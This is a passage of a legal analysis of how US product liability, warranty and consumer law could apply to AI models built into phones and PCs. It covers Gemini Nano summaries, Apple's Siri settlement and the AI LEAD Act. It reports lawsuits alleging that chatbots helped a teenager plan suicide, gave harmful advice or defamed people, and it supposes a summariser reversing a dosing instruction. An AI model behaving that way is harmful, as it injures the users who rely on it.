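|---|---|
| Gemini Nano reverses instructions on any phone | Liable, because the component itself is defective |
| Samsung's seven-word limit causes the error, and Google supplied only a general model | Not liable |
| Samsung's limit causes the error, but Google tailored the model to the feature | Probably liable for the combination |
| Apple trained its own model on answers from Gemini | Probably not a component supplier |

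The official comments on section 5 help with the third row. A supplier participates substantially if, for example, it designs a component specifically for the manufacturer's product at the manufacturer's invitation, but not if it only follows the buyer's specifications or gives technical advice. An adapter that Google trained for one Samsung feature would be good evidence of participation, while the general summarising function that Google offers to every app developer would not.

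Google's role in the iPhone's models is harder to classify. Apple's description of the models as "custom-built" with Google suggests joint design, but if Google only provided Gemini's answers for training, its role was closer to supplying advice or raw material. A court could order both companies to hand over the contract and engineering records that the public has not seen.

Samsung and Apple would also face claims as the makers of the finished phones. As in the EU, a PC brand can be liable for a machine it did not build. Many states allow claims against the shop too, though some protect a shop that did not cause the defect, as long as the manufacturer can be sued.

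In many states, the patient would also have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. An expert could build a version of the summariser that displays the original message whenever the summary omits a negation or dose, then test both versions on the same texts. The expert could do this even though the phone keeps no log.

### The settlement and the order's authority

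Google rejected the ruling and said it had not made the app "or any component part of it". In July 2025 the judge refused to let the defendants appeal immediately, according to the National Law Review. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case but gave the parties 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The agreement included Google and the two founders, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*.

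So no jury decided whether Google had supplied a component, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Her order doesn't bind other judges, even in Florida. Lawyers can still cite it, and a model developer has to consider that a similar claim may get as far as the exchange of evidence, where it may have to disclose its safety tests. That prospect can make a settlement attractive.

In the order, Conway let Garcia pursue a claim that Google had knowingly assisted a wrong, partly because Google's own researchers had described the dangers of its models. If a company's internal tests find a fault and it releases the model unchanged, the results can therefore help a claimant later. But a company that avoids testing for this reason risks a claim that it was careless.

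### The mushroom book and the 2026 cases

The older precedent against such claims is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, which a federal appeals court in California decided in 1991. Two people picked and ate mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. The court held that the book's contents were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. It feared that strict liability for ideas would discourage people from publishing.

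The same court distinguished aviation charts, which other courts had treated as products. It compared a chart to a compass and suggested that software that "fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might be similar. This remark did not decide the case, but it helps a patient who was given a false summary, because suppliers design a summariser to shorten a message without changing its meaning. A chatbot's own advice about which mushrooms are safe is much closer to the book. European law may come to draw a similar distinction after the *KRONE* case.

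Courts have typically treated software as a service rather than a product, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). In March 2026, a California jury found Meta negligent in a social media case, but the judge had kept the product liability claims from the jury because she did not consider the platforms products. Other California courts have disagreed, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains. A patient who could not use product liability law might still win by proving negligence, for example by showing that Google never tested Gemini Nano on dosing instructions.

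The AI companies still dispute the point. Google asked a judge to dismiss a case over a Gemini user's suicide, arguing that the claims about design were really about the chatbot's output (MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026)). In October, OpenAI told a Florida court that ChatGPT cannot be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A California order placed twelve ChatGPT cases under one judge, which may lead to a more influential ruling, but the order concerned only how to manage the cases.

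The suit closest to a preinstalled model began in November 2026. In EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), the family's lawyers allege that a 13-year-old girl came to depend on Gemini on her school Chromebook, and that it helped her plan her suicide. They say she had not looked for a chatbot and that it appeared in Google Search. Like many phone owners, she did not choose the model. But this version of Gemini runs on Google's servers, so Google may have records that would not exist for an on-device model.

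Suppliers may also invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for other people's content. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected this defence for chatbots. The supplier of a summariser has a slightly better argument, since someone else wrote the original message and the law's definitions mention software that can "digest" content. But the summariser, not the pharmacist, produced the false instruction. The law's definition of a protected service also refers to access to a server, which is hard to apply to a phone working offline.

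### Losses that product liability leaves out

Even if a model counts as a product, the economic loss rule bars most product liability claims for purely financial losses. The patient can claim for an overdose and its medical costs, but the rule generally bars claims by someone who loses $3,000 because a summary garbled a bank's warning, or by a buyer whose phone is merely worth less than expected. It leaves such losses to contract and consumer law, on the theory that buyers and sellers can agree who bears them.

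In December 2025, a federal court in New York similarly dismissed claims about addictive platform design because state law required a physical injury. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, treats this as a limit on suits against AI companies too.

Defamation law would again apply to a false summary that damages someone's reputation. In July 2026 a Delaware court allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to continue a suit against Google over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). That decision also came before any trial.

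US tort law does less to make sellers repair a fault after sale. Under the Restatement, a seller that learns of a serious danger may have to warn customers if it can reach them. But it generally has to recall the product only if a statute or regulator requires it to, or if it has already begun a recall itself. A phone supplier can easily send a warning to connected devices, so a court might expect one, but the supplier could give that warning without correcting the model.

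### Apple's advertisements for a missing Siri

Apple demonstrated a more personal Siri in June 2024 and advertised it with the iPhone 16 that September. In March 2025 it postponed the features and withdrew the advertisements, which had run for months, according to MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action* (2026). Peter Landsheft sued that month in federal court in San Jose, alleging false advertising and unfair competition (Axios' *Apple sued for false advertising over Apple Intelligence* (2025)).

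The buyers argued that they had paid extra for a phone because of features it didn't have (The Daily Record's *Apple settles lawsuit over late Siri AI features for $250M* (2026)). They did not need to show that Siri had harmed or misled anyone.

The advertising industry's own watchdog, the National Advertising Division, had reached a similar conclusion in April 2025. It recommended that Apple change or drop several claims about Apple Intelligence, including the suggestion that the new Siri was "available now". Apple disagreed with some of the findings but said it would follow the recommendations. The division cannot fine companies, but it can refer them to regulators if they refuse to cooperate. Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026) notes that such cases attract the attention of class-action lawyers.

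Apple agreed to the settlement in May 2026 without admitting wrongdoing. It covers about 36 million iPhone 16 and iPhone 15 Pro devices bought in the United States between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025, with payments of $25 to $95 per device, according to The Next Web. Loeb & Loeb put the number of devices at 37 million and the estimated damages at $2.26 billion. That is about $61 per phone, or 5.5 percent of the average price of $1,110.

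The settlement fund is about 11 percent of that estimate. If every owner claimed, they would receive less than $7 per device, even before lawyers' fees. Paying $25 per device would exhaust the fund after 10 million claims, and paying $95 would exhaust it after about 2.6 million. The advertised payments are therefore possible only if most owners never file a claim.

AARP, an organisation for older Americans, has published instructions for filing claims, which suggests that the court gave the preliminary approval needed to notify buyers. It is unclear whether the court has since given final approval. Law360's *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI* reports that Apple also said it expected to deliver more Siri features at no extra cost.

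*Landsheft* enforces a promise to supply a feature, not a duty to make it safe. Apple's false news alerts appeared in the same months that these buyers bought their phones, but the settlement pays them nothing extra for those errors. If Apple had released an unreliable Siri on time, the main complaint in this case would have disappeared. Apple's executives later said they had delayed the features because an early version was not reliable enough. Once the advertisements had run, delaying was the safest decision for users, but it also exposed Apple to the lawsuit. Apple could have avoided this conflict by not advertising unfinished features.

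### Warranties, consumer law and "as is" licences

Buyers and regulators have other legal tools, but most depend on what the seller promised or how it misled people.

| Law | Who can use it | When it could reach a false summary |
|---|---|---|
| Express warranty | The buyer | The seller made a specific promise, such as accurate summaries |
| Implied warranty | The buyer | The phone is unfit for ordinary use, and the seller has not validly excluded the warranty |
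| State consumer statutes | Buyers and, usually, state attorneys general | The company misled people or used an unfair practice |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The company's conduct was deceptive or unfair |

An implied warranty guarantees only ordinary quality, so a rare error probably would not make a whole phone unfit for use. As under EU sales law, frequent errors or prominent advertising of the feature would strengthen the buyer's case.

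State consumer protection statutes can also apply to safety if a company has misrepresented it. In October 2026, Texas sued OpenAI under the state's consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. In *Garcia*, Conway allowed a claim under Florida's statute because the chatbot characters had allegedly insisted that they were real people. Such a claim is weaker against a phone supplier that labels its AI summaries and warns about errors.

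In 2025 the FTC accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate when tests on general text had found 53 percent. The FTC required the company to have evidence for future accuracy claims. Samsung or Apple would need similar evidence if it advertised an error rate for summaries, but neither has to publish one.

The FTC can also act against an unfair practice even if the company made no false promise. It must show that the practice causes substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. A summary that hides a reversed dosing instruction might meet that test if such summaries were common. The supplier would reply that readers can avoid the harm by opening the message. Injured people cannot sue under this law, and the FTC's power to obtain money for them is limited.

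Companies use software licences to try to exclude many claims. Apple's iPhone licence has long provided the software "as is", a term meant to exclude implied warranties, including the promise that the software is fit for ordinary use. The licence has also long warned against relying on the software where errors could cause injury. It has capped Apple's liability at $250, except where the law requires more for personal injury.

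The federal Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act limits these exclusions. A company that gives a written warranty on a consumer product generally cannot exclude implied warranties on it altogether. Some companies warrant the hardware but license the software separately, so a buyer may have to argue that the preinstalled model is part of the phone. Several states further restrict "as is" sales to consumers. Under the Restatement, these exclusions also do not defeat a product liability claim for injury from a new product.

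The licence can have more effect on where a buyer sues. Microsoft's US licence for Windows and Samsung's phone warranty have long required individual arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute and customers cannot join a class action. Apple's iPhone licence has had no such clause. Few people pursue small losses alone, so such a clause can leave a widespread fault without any private remedy.

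### The AI LEAD Act and new state laws

The AI LEAD Act (*S. 2937*), which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle the dispute over whether AI is a product. It would let individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue developers over defective design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous AI systems.

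A deployer, a company that uses someone else's system, would count as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section*. Otherwise, a deployer could ask the court to dismiss it from the case if the developer was solvent and available to sue, according to the National Law Review.

For a Dell laptop, Microsoft would fairly clearly be responsible for its model, and Dell could probably leave the case. On a Samsung phone, Samsung might call itself a deployer of Gemini Nano, but the patient could reply that Samsung developed the summary feature as a separate AI system. The bill's division between developers and deployers fits a company that only passes on a finished product better than one that builds on it.

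The National Law Review describes deployers as liable under the bill for "unauthorized" modifications. If a court read it that way, a law firm whose adapter weakened Phi Silica's refusals might avoid liability because Microsoft had allowed adapters. Microsoft would then face a claim over the adapter's training data, which it had never seen.

The bill would also invalidate contract terms that waive rights, bar particular courts or procedures, or unreasonably limit liability. This could weaken "as is" and compulsory arbitration clauses and protect small app developers from unfair terms in their contracts with Apple, Google or Microsoft.

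The Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager* makes the supporters' argument that the threat of lawsuits would encourage companies to build safer systems without Congress prescribing how. A federal right to sue would also help people in states whose courts do not treat software as a product. It would override state law only where the two conflicted, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, so states could keep stronger protections. But companies could then face up to fifty sets of additional rules.

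The main fairness objection is that the bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm had happened earlier. A company could therefore be liable under rules that did not exist when it released the model. Small developers might also struggle to pay for defending a case over a free app.

Congress has not passed the bill. In late August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it as introduced. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

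Since January 2026, a defendant in California that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Google therefore could not defend against a patient's claim there by saying that Gemini Nano dropped the "not" on its own. The patient would still have to prove that there was a defect or carelessness and that the false summary caused the overdose.

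California's law on companion chatbots, which the family in *Emma* also relies on, took effect at the same time. It requires operators to have procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets injured people sue. It covers systems that provide human-like conversation and can meet a user's social needs. A phone maker that turned its assistant into a companion might have to comply, but the law would not cover a feature that only shortens a pharmacist's message.
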